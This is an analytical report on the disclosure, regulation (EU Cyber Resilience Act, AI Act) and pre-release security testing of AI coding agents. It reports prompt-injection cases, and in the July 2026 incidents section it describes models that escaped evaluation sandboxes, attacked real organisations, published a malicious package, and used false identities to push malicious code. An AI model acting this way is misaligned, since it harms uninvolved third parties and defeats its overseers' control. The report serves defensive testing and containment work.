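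Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, or after seven days if attackers are already using it. The 90-day period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team can make exceptions to prevent harm on a very large scale, and has done so five times in 12 years. Shepherd (2026) notes in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the shorter deadlines will apply to volunteers who maintain open-source software as well as to companies.

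Embargoes have also become harder to keep. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, describes two that failed within a month. The research firm Calif had found serious flaws in PHP and Java, which run much of the web, and the details of both leaked before the agreed dates. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released their Java fixes the afternoon Calif announced the leak. Those fixes must have been nearly ready, so this doesn't show that vendors can always respond within hours.

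The Cline case is closer to coding agents. Adnan Khan waited 39 days before publishing the flaw. If the signs he found do point to earlier tampering, keeping the flaw secret was no longer protecting anyone by then. But publishing it didn't make Cline's users safe either, because the company cancelled the wrong key.

Air Security waited 79 to 108 days, depending on when in June it reported Plugin4Shell, and then published the full method while Copilot was still vulnerable. For Gemini CLI, waiting longer would have achieved nothing, since Google had already declined to fix the flaw. Publishing the method is harder to defend for Copilot. Its users could reduce the risk by restricting who could add plugin sources, but they didn't need the full method to do that.

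Partial publication is often better in such a case. The researcher names the product, describes the effect and explains how users can protect themselves, but withholds what an attacker would need to reproduce the flaw. Calif published its account of the Java flaw without its working attacks on particular applications. Li reported flaws in coding agents to their vendors on 22 November 2026 with a 90-day deadline, and has left the exact triggers out of the preprint until fixes are available. Soon after each report, Project Zero announces only the vendor, the product and the date.

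How much withholding details protects people depends on the type of flaw. Withholding the trigger for a harness bug may delay attackers, though perhaps not for long if they have a capable model to help them search for it. Withholding the wording of a planted instruction achieves less, because an attacker who knows that the agent can be misled can write another. A warning without technical details is nearly as useful to users as a full report, because they can turn off auto-approve or move unfamiliar projects to a disposable machine without knowing how the attack works.

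Researchers can generally justify a shorter wait before publishing a flaw in a preview than in a finished product, because the vendor can suspend a preview and fewer companies depend on it for daily work. A planned launch should also bring the deadline forward. If the vendor intends to offer the product to everyone in six weeks, a researcher who allows the customary 90 days may be keeping quiet while thousands of new customers install it with the flaw.

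## What do laws and official guidance require before release?

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*), adopted in 2024, will require any company releasing a new coding agent in the EU to assess its security risks, test it regularly and ship it without known exploitable flaws. Only the Act's reporting duties apply so far. The EU's AI Act mostly covers the model rather than the agent built on it, and American work on agent security is largely research and voluntary arrangements. None of these sets an acceptable attack success rate.

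### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose expected use includes a connection to a device or network. The supplier must be acting commercially, but the product can be free. Whether software counts as a product depends mainly on where it runs. A program that runs on the user's device is a product, while a service used only through a browser generally isn't, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide to the Commission's July 2026 guidance.

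Claude Code, Cursor and IBM's Bob run on a developer's machine, so the Act covers them if their makers supply them in the EU. Google's Jules runs on Google's servers, so the Act probably doesn't cover it unless it supports a product that users install.

The model behind an installed agent usually runs on a remote server. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the remote software or was responsible for its development. Anthropic develops both Claude Code and the model it normally uses, so the model service is probably part of the product. IBM's Bob also uses models from Anthropic and Mistral. Those services may not count as part of Bob because IBM didn't develop the models, but IBM would still have to consider the risks of relying on them.

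Many coding agents are open-source. Publishing code for free doesn't by itself bring it under the Act, but a company that gives a program away to earn money from another service may be acting commercially. So the Act probably covers an agent that a company gives away in order to sell access to its models, but not a volunteer's unpaid project.

### What a manufacturer must do

The manufacturer must first assess the product's risks, for its intended purpose and for any use it can reasonably foresee. For a coding agent, foreseeable use surely includes auto-approve, where the user has switched off approval prompts. If a vendor's customers often do this, its assessment can't assume that users read every prompt.

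Several of the Act's security requirements bear on malicious code execution. Where the risk assessment shows that they apply, the product must:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the manufacturer supplies it;
- have a secure default configuration;
- protect commands, programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised;
- limit the ways an attacker can get in, and the damage from an incident;
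- record relevant internal activity, with a way for the user to opt out.

These requirements don't mention prompt injection. But if planted text gets an agent to run a stranger's program, or to switch on auto-approve in its own settings, the result looks much like the unauthorised changes in the third item.

The first item is harder to apply. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Bob's misreading of compound commands fits both definitions. A model's tendency to follow planted text arguably does too, since researchers have repeatedly exploited it in working products. But if every such tendency counted as an exploitable vulnerability, vendors might be unable to sell any coding agent, because no model is known to resist every attack.

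The Commission's guidance suggests a less drastic reading. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that a manufacturer can't eliminate all risk, but must reduce the remaining risk enough to meet the Act's requirements before releasing a product. It can't decide what is enough based on its own appetite for risk, its commercial strategy or its costs. If the available safeguards aren't enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a vendor that couldn't make its model resistant enough could run every command in a sandbox by default. The harness therefore matters more under the Act than a model's benchmark score would suggest.

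The Act also requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security for as long as the manufacturer supports the product, normally at least five years. Orrick reports that under the guidance, manufacturers must check whether new threats require new tests, rather than mechanically repeat the same ones. This would count against a vendor that relied on a fixed set of attacks, or on an outdated automated attacker like the one that made Opus 5 look nearly safe.

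Manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, give researchers a contact address and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Once a fix is available, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected products. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. Anthropic, Google and GitHub issued no advisories after patching their agents against Comment and Control. Such an omission would be hard to reconcile with the publication requirement.

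Most manufacturers can declare for themselves that a product complies with the Act. Stricter procedures apply to certain listed categories, such as browsers, password managers and operating systems, but coding agents aren't listed. Software that runs isolated containers is, but an agent doesn't fall into that category just because it includes such software. A coding agent could therefore go on sale without testing by an outside body.

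The manufacturer must keep its risk assessment and test reports for at least ten years and give them to the authorities on a reasoned request. It doesn't have to publish either. Customers must receive information about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this to include an attack success rate.

### When the duties apply

According to the Commission's timeline in *Cyber Resilience Act*, the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

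When a manufacturer learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability, it must report the vulnerability to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. A demonstration such as PromptArmor's wouldn't trigger this duty, because the researchers weren't malicious and reported no victims.

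Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that lead or could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. The deadlines are similar, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour one. A vendor might therefore have to report a successful attack through planted text even if it doesn't regard the model's behaviour as a vulnerability. The unauthorised release of Cline in February 2026 would probably have counted as a severe incident, but it happened seven months before the duty began.

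A product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the Act's other requirements only if it later undergoes a "substantial modification". The European Commission's draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) says that all copies of a software version count as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers it, and that minor updates keep the original date. IBM launched Bob in April 2026, so with only minor updates it could still be selling Bob in 2028 without meeting those requirements.

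That is unlikely to last for a product that changes as often as a coding agent. An update counts as a substantial modification if it increases the security risk in a way the manufacturer's first assessment didn't foresee, or changes the product's intended purpose. Letting an agent control a company's cloud services might qualify. Replacing the model is a less obvious case. A new model could be easier to hijack even if the vendor hasn't changed the harness, and the vendor could learn this only by testing.

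### What the Act allows during a beta

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a tool that only the vendor's own staff use, because the tool isn't on the market. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give the example of development tools that a manufacturer makes for itself. The Act would not have covered IBM's internal use of Bob.

EU law makes an exception for alpha and beta versions. National authorities cannot block unfinished software that fails to meet the requirements if the manufacturer supplies it only for the limited period needed for testing. The software must carry a visible notice stating that it doesn't comply and won't be available for any purpose other than testing.

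The Act's preamble adds that manufacturers should assess the risks before releasing a beta, meet the security and vulnerability-handling requirements "to the extent possible", and not force users to upgrade to test versions. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself, so these expectations are weaker than the conditions on time and labelling.

Suppose that in February 2028 a company invites 300 developers in France and Germany to a closed beta of a new coding agent, which it plans to sell to everyone in June. In March, a researcher reports that the approval prompt leaves out part of some commands, much as Bob's did.

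| Matter | Closed beta, February 2028 | General availability, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Should meet them as far as possible, after a risk assessment | Must meet all that apply to the product |
| Label | Visible notice that the software doesn't comply and is only for testing | CE marking and a declaration that the product complies |
| The flaw reported in March | Should fix it as far as possible, but may continue the beta | Can't launch with the flaw if attackers could exploit it in practice |
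| Publishing details of a fix | Expected as far as possible | Required, with a delay allowed in justified cases |
| A real attack that runs malware | Unclear whether the company must report it | Early warning within 24 hours |

The company has known about the flaw since March, so the rules would require it to repair the prompt or postpone the launch. If IBM had faced this rule in April 2026, it would have had to resolve PromptArmor's finding before selling Bob. But customers still might not have learned how IBM resolved it. If a company fixes a flaw before the first finished version, that version never had the flaw, and the Act doesn't clearly require an advisory for people who used only the beta.

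The reporting duty during a beta is unclear because the official texts are hard to reconcile, but a careful vendor would report a real attack anyway. The Act describes a beta as software that the manufacturer makes available on the market. The Commission's draft guidance states that unfinished code shared for testing isn't placed on the market, although the Act defines placing a product on the market as first making it available there.

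The Act doesn't limit the number of testers or days, so even a public preview could qualify for the exception. But it would be hard to argue that a preview exists only for testing if customers use it for ordinary work for a year. A version number below 1.0, like that of Codex, wouldn't be enough to show that a release is only for testing.

### What the EU AI Act asks of the model's provider

The AI Act, another EU regulation from 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and to give the companies that build products on them enough information to understand their abilities and limits. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that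 month, the Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These mainly concern what a model might do or help people do. A provider could reasonably include the hijacking of millions of agents in its assessment, but neither the Act nor the code's list of four risks names it specifically.

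Even a thorough assessment of the model wouldn't cover the agent. When IBM's coding agent Bob runs on Claude, Anthropic is responsible for the model under the AI Act. IBM will be responsible for Bob, including the harness and default settings, under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that makes both the model and the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, will have both sets of duties.

The AI Act has a more direct rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or behaviour, which would cover hijacking. A general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, although a company could use one to build such a system. Orrick notes that later Commission guidance may address how the two acts interact.

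### American standards work and early access to models

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works directly on agent hijacking, which NIST classes as a type of indirect prompt injection. The January 2025 tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured agent hijacking.

In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. In the notice, published by NIST (2026), CAISI warned that agents may be susceptible to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits" and that the risks could affect public safety. An agency may later use the responses to such a request to write guidance, but the request itself doesn't require vendors to run tests or delay releases.

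The White House has moved faster on access to models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models until 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

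It is unclear whether the government tests for hijacking or only for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. In any case, the early access is to models, so government testers would learn little about an agent that another company later builds on one.

### Advice from security agencies and OWASP

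National cybersecurity agencies have given more specific but voluntary advice. In *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the American agency CISA and partners in other countries advised developers to release AI systems only after effective security evaluation, such as red-teaming, and to tell users about known limitations. The advice about limitations comes closer than the Cyber Resilience Act to asking vendors to publish failures, though a general warning would probably satisfy it. The British agency's December 2025 article on prompt injection went further on design, advising developers to limit what a model can do if a prompt injection succeeds.

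OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, issued its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Hijacking of an agent's goals is first on the list, and unexpected code execution has its own entry. OWASP's recommendations include running code in isolated environments, limiting an agent's privileges and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The list helps vendors decide what to test, but it doesn't establish how well a safeguard must work. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the effectiveness of safeguards varied widely between products.

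Security agencies' advice can later gain some legal force, because a regulator judging whether a vendor's safeguards were appropriate may well compare them with what the agencies recommended at the time.

### What no rule settles

There is no published attack success rate below which a vendor's agent counts as safe enough to release. Any single number would be hard to defend because the result depends so much on the test. A regulator could instead specify a method, such as a minimum number of adaptive attempts against the product in its default settings. The EU's technical standards might eventually do this. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the two main standards, on secure development and handling vulnerabilities, were due by 31 October 2026, and others will follow by October 2027. A manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply, so a standard that left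 out planted text would give vendors little reason to test for it.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. According to the European Commission's FAQs, whether a product is defective depends partly on the safety people can expect from it, and cybersecurity requirements are relevant to this. Courts may therefore have to decide, before regulators do, how much resistance to planted text a user is entitled to expect from a coding agent. The directive compensates individuals, though, so it would do little for a company whose source code an attacker had stolen.

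The rules also let vendors keep their failure rates private. Customers can push for disclosure, because the Cyber Resilience Act lets any public or private buyer set stricter requirements for the products it buys. A bank or ministry could refuse to buy a coding agent unless the vendor disclosed how often attacks succeeded against the version being sold, in its default settings, and let an outside tester repeat the measurement.

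## What should a responsible evaluation before release involve?

A vendor should test its safeguards one at a time, then test the whole product as customers will run it, and decide before seeing the results which findings would delay the launch. Laws and official guidance leave most of the details to the vendor, but the failures documented so far suggest a programme of seven steps. The vendor also needs to contain the tests, because in 2026 AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations.

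### Planning, and testing each safeguard alone

The first step is to write a threat model, a document that lists who might attack the agent, where they can place text or code, what the agent can reach and which outcomes count as a compromise. Without one, testers tend to repeat the attacks they already know and can miss an entire route of attack. At Cline, for example, tracing each file that the issue-sorting agent could write, and which program used that file next, would have led testers to the keys for publishing releases. The threat model should also list misled models, harness bugs and malicious packages separately.

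The vendor then tests each safeguard alone, to catch any that are documented but don't work. The tester can do this without misleading a model, by passing proposed actions straight to the harness and comparing its decisions with what happens on the machine. For an approval prompt, she could generate thousands of harmless commands, joined and nested in as many ways as the shell accepts, and check that the prompt lists every program that starts. This would probably have exposed the flaw in IBM's Bob before any outsider used it. Such tests require few resources, and the vendor can easily confirm a repair because a harness bug causes the same failure every time.

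A safeguard can also work as designed but leave another way to reach the result it was meant to prevent. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise harness makers to test alternative paths to any operation they want to block.

Evidence that a safeguard worked should come from outside that safeguard. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes using an independent verifier. If a network rule is supposed to block a connection, the verifier checks separately collected network records to see whether it did. A harness that parses a command incorrectly may also log it incorrectly, so a tester who relied on its log could miss the bug.

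### Testing the whole product

The third step is to test the finished product, with its model, harness and extensions together. This catches failures that appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a safeguard in Claude Fable 5.1 handed requests to an older model that was easier to trick.

Testers should try at least the default settings and the most permissive ones, with auto-approve on, the sandbox off and outside tools connected. The default result best shows the risk an ordinary customer faces. The permissive result shows how much protection the model provides by itself, which matters because many customers switch these safeguards off. Testers should also try an installation that somebody has used for a few weeks. PromptArmor's attack on Bob worked only if the user had permanently approved one command, so tests that always began with a fresh installation could have missed it.

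Outsiders then attack the product and revise their attacks when they fail. They look for attacks the vendor's staff didn't think of, including ones that get past safeguards tuned to a familiar test set. They need the version the vendor plans to release, a description of its safeguards and enough time. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, mentions a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for evaluations before release. That may be long enough to run prepared scenarios thousands of times, but it leaves little time to find an unfamiliar way to attack a new harness. The vendor should also agree in advance to let the outsiders publish their results.

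The fifth step is to measure utility, though in practice this happens alongside the other steps. It shows whether an agent resists attacks only because it does very little, and whether safeguards are so obstructive that users will turn them off. Zhu and colleagues also recommend measuring execution costs. An agent that finishes its task after 20 blocked attempts would get full marks for utility, but the developer would have waited, and perhaps paid, for all 20.

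### Release criteria and retesting

The vendor should write its release criteria before testing starts, because a team close to its launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The harness and the model need different criteria. If a flaw in the harness lets a command run without the user's approval, any attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it reliably, so the vendor can require that every known flaw of this kind be fixed before release. No model is known to resist every attack, so the criterion for the model has to be a maximum rate of successful attacks.

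That rate determines how much testing the vendor needs. By the 3/n rule, if 1,500 independent attempts all fail, the vendor can be 95% confident that the true success rate for those kinds of attack is below 0.2%. If one attempt succeeds, the vendor needs about 2,400 attempts to reach the same conclusion. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, it needs 30,000 attempts without a success. The criteria should also limit the success rate in the worst scenario, not just the average.

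The release criteria should also specify what happens after a failure. The vendor should test the repaired product with the attacks that succeeded and with some that its developers have never seen. The person who applies the criteria needs the authority to delay the launch, and preferably shouldn't be responsible for meeting the launch date.

The last step is to retest whenever the model, harness or an extension changes, in case the update undoes earlier protection. Vendors could do this even if they release new versions often. The 2,500 trials in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark took 589 hours of agent time in total, or about 14 minutes each, so a vendor with 100 machines could run a test of that size overnight, in about six hours.

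Skilled outside testers can't repeat their work every night, so a vendor could reserve it for a new model, a new kind of permission or a major change to the harness. Lu suggests reusing earlier evidence about safeguards where it still applies and focusing new checks on what has changed. This requires the vendor to know what has changed. A company that builds its agent on somebody else's model needs advance notice of updates, and a company that runs a catalogue of extensions has to check each new version of them.

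### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations of the models' cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only for internal research.

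OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment left them connected to it. In four of the runs, models attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious package in the public collection for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic missed a set of runs in its first search, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

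These incidents were failures of containment, not prompt injections. No third party had planted text to mislead the models, which were trying to complete the tasks their evaluators had set. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, makes the same distinction. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. The incidents therefore don't show how often planted text succeeds. They matter for coding agents because testers who try to make an agent run malware depend on the same kind of containment.

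Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

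Impossible tasks seem to make this behaviour more likely. OpenAI's evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorised messages to each other.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in the same month, because it had deliberately connected its test agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, although no agent broke out of its sandbox. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Threat models also go out of date as agents improve, so they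 need a review date.

### Keeping the tests safe

Tests of resistance to malware can use a harmless stand-in that records that it ran. Until it runs, the stand-in has to look like any other unknown program. If the agent or an action classifier can tell that it is harmless, they may allow it for that reason, which would make the measured attack success rate too high. If it is obviously part of a test, a model might refuse it more readily than a real attack.

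Stand-ins should also stay out of public package collections. Strangers could install them there, as they did with the package that Anthropic's model published.

Each trial should run on a disposable machine that the tester destroys afterwards. Ge and colleagues point out that an agent can put an unsafe setting in a file that the system loads at startup, so that the setting also affects later sessions. Tests of memory need two sessions on the same machine, but the tester can destroy it after the second.

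The test machine should hold no live credentials. Fake keys work just as well for testing whether an agent would leak a secret, and the tester can set them to raise an alarm if anyone tries to use them. The agent still has to reach its model, which normally requires a real key. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers of its less restricted models to keep that key outside the test environment and to block all other outside connections by default.

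Network access needs the most care, because all of these incidents involved it. Testers should list and test every outbound path before a run, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends, and keep network records during the run. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes that an evaluation can't rely on a boundary that testers only assume exists. Anthropic now also wants testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access.

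OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models attacked a real website during a test by Irregular because the test's fictional target happened to have the same name. Irregular now intends to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone could register a site with the same name at any time.

A tester who switches off the agent's safeguards to measure the model alone needs a barrier that doesn't depend on those safeguards. Lu recommends a second, separately enforced boundary around the sandbox, with the monitoring equipment between the two. The agent can then cross the inner boundary without reaching anything real, and the tester can keep watching. Lu would stop the run if something threatened the outer boundary, if the run reached a preset limit, or if the testers could no longer monitor it properly.

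Anthropic also asks testers to state in the prompt what the agent may and may not access. This makes sense when testing hacking skill, but it could distort a test of prompt injection, because customers don't give their agents such instructions. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the evaluation that had gone wrong. If the wording around a model has that much influence, an added warning might make a coding agent look safer than the version customers use. Testers should therefore enforce access limits through the environment and leave the prompt as a customer would write it.

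A person or program also has to monitor the test while it runs. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flagged most of the legitimate hacking too. An injection test should be easier to monitor, because the tester knows what the stand-in will do and can stop the test if any other unexpected program or connection appears. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

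Stopping the agent may not stop everything it has started. The agent may have scheduled a task, passed work to another agent or launched a program that keeps running. Lu gives the example of a program that acts when the agent stops sending it a signal, so the tester has to disable the program before shutting the agent down. OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

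The American guidance is voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. A small company that builds a coding agent on another developer's model might not think the guidance applies to it, though it would face some of the same risks. Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

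### What invited testers are owed

Closed beta testers take a risk that mainly benefits the vendor and its later customers. They should at least get a plain warning, more specific than IBM's statement that auto-approved commands were high risk. The warning should explain that text in a project can lead the agent to run a stranger's program, that the safeguards may not work, and that testers should keep real keys and private code off the machine.

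Safe defaults protect the testers who don't read the warning or forget it. The vendor can release the beta with the sandbox on, network access limited to an approved list, and no option to approve commands permanently. It also needs to know what happens when people loosen these settings, as later customers will. To find out, it could ask for volunteers and lend them disposable machines, so that testers don't try the looser settings on their work computers.

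Testers need a way to report flaws to someone who will answer and can suspend the beta. Cline removed its issue-sorting system only after Adnan Khan's private messages failed and he published the flaw. A vendor can avoid such delays by naming a contact, promising a reply within a few days and telling testers whom to contact if they don't get one.

Testers also need legal protection for research done in good faith. Looking for flaws can break a product's terms of use, particularly if they forbid examining the code, and in some countries it may raise questions under computer-crime law. The vendor can promise in writing not to take action against testers who use their own machines and accounts, avoid other people's data and report what they find. This promise should override any confidentiality clause in the beta agreement, at least once an agreed deadline has passed. It binds only the vendor,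 so a tester who wants to plant text in a monitoring service run by another company needs that company's permission or a separate test account arranged by the vendor.

When the vendor fixes a flaw, it should tell everyone who had access to the affected version, including people who have left the beta. They need to know what an attacker could have done, which versions were vulnerable and whether to replace any keys.

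### How two layers can fail together

Suppose that 50,000 people use a coding agent, that each person's agent encounters one hostile text a month, and that 0.2% of these encounters end with an attacker's program running. The expected number of compromises each month is:

50,000 × 1 × 0.002 = 100

Now add a sandbox that contains 99% of these programs, whatever method the attacker used to mislead the model. Only one compromise a month remains:

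100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1

The numbers are illustrative, and the frequency of hostile encounters is especially uncertain. If only one user in 100 met a hostile text each month, every result would be 100 times smaller. The second result also depends on the two layers failing independently. Let s be the share of the attacks misleading the model that also defeat the sandbox through the same flaw. The sandbox still contains 99% of the others, so the expected number of compromises becomes:

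100 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.01]

| Situation | Expected compromises a month |
|---|---|
| No sandbox | 100 |
| Sandbox that fails independently | 1 |
| One flaw defeats both layers in 10% of the attacks that mislead the model | About 11 |
| One flaw defeats both layers in all the attacks that mislead the model | 100 |
| A harness bug bypasses both the model and the sandbox, and 1% of hostile texts come with files that exploit it | About 501 |

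If one flaw defeats both layers in a tenth of the attacks, the sandbox lets through about 11 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. This could happen if the text that misleads the model also leads it to request wider access and give an explanation that persuades the user to grant it. Anthropic found a comparable weakness in its monitoring. One type of monitor would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. A monitor that used only network records could not have been misled by that reasoning.

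The last row of the table is worse than the first row, which has no sandbox, because the 0.2% rate no longer offers any protection. Every attack that exploits the bug succeeds, since the model doesn't have to follow an instruction. Some of the flaws Manifold Security found were of this type.

Multiplying two published rates is not enough to measure this overlap. A tester would need about 300 attacks that misled the model, none of which escaped the sandbox, to be 95% confident that the sandbox contains at least 99% of such attacks. At a success rate of 0.2%, collecting them would take roughly 150,000 attempts. An easier method is to save the actions that misled models have proposed in earlier tests and run them directly against the sandbox. These actions are better test cases than commands the sandbox's designers thought of, but they can't reveal a bug that bypasses the model altogether.

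### Three release policies

A vendor that knows of a way to make its agent run an attacker's code has three main choices. It can hold the release until it has fixed the flaw, release the agent with restricted defaults, or release it with warnings.

The strongest argument for holding the release is that only the vendor can easily prevent the harm. Before launch it can fix a single version, but afterwards thousands of customers have to install the fix, and some will be slow to do so while attackers study it to learn what was wrong. Customers can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. If an attacker uses the flaw to steal a developer's publishing keys, people who later install that developer's software can't protect themselves either, even though they never agreed to use the agent.

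If the rule covers only known flaws, vendors have a reason not to look for them, so it also has to require a certain amount of testing. It has to exempt the model's tendency to follow some planted text, because no vendor has eliminated that. Delaying a release can also leave customers less safe if they keep using an older model that is easier to mislead.

Releasing with restricted defaults lets people use the agent while limiting what a successful attack can do. Real use exposes flaws that tests miss, because customers have unusual tools, old operating systems and projects that testers would be unlikely to create. Outside researchers can also examine the product, as PromptArmor did with Bob. A restricted release keeps much of the benefit of real use and outside research, and the vendor can loosen the settings as evidence accumulates.

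The restrictions may themselves be broken, as Bob's approval prompt was. Restricted defaults are therefore a good way to protect against a model that sometimes follows planted text, but only if the vendor has tested that they still hold when the model follows it. They also have to leave the agent useful enough that most people don't switch them off right away.

The argument for releasing with warnings is strongest for a small group of experienced testers. They can choose their own precautions, and many of them can't do their work if the vendor has locked the settings. Open access also brings in researchers the vendor would not have thought to invite, and a flaw they find in the first month might otherwise have stayed hidden for a year. If the vendor publishes its known weaknesses, rather than waiting until it has none, testers and researchers can begin by investigating those.

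Ordinary use is less likely to reveal successful attacks. In a beta with 300 users and the rates assumed above, only about 0.6 attacks a month would succeed without a sandbox. A warning is also weak protection for people who aren't looking for flaws. In Anthropic's study, most paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command shown on their screen, so few customers are likely to act on a general caution they read weeks earlier.

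The choice between these policies should depend on the stage of release and the type of flaw. Warnings can be enough in a closed beta if the testers work on disposable machines. At general availability, a vendor should hold the release for any known flaw that lets code run despite a limit the product claims to enforce, and use restricted defaults to guard against the remaining chance that the model will follow planted text. Holding a release doesn't have to mean a long delay. IBM had eleven weeks between PromptArmor's report and version 1.0.0 of Bob. It could have used that time to repair the approval prompt while the beta continued with permanent approvals switched off.
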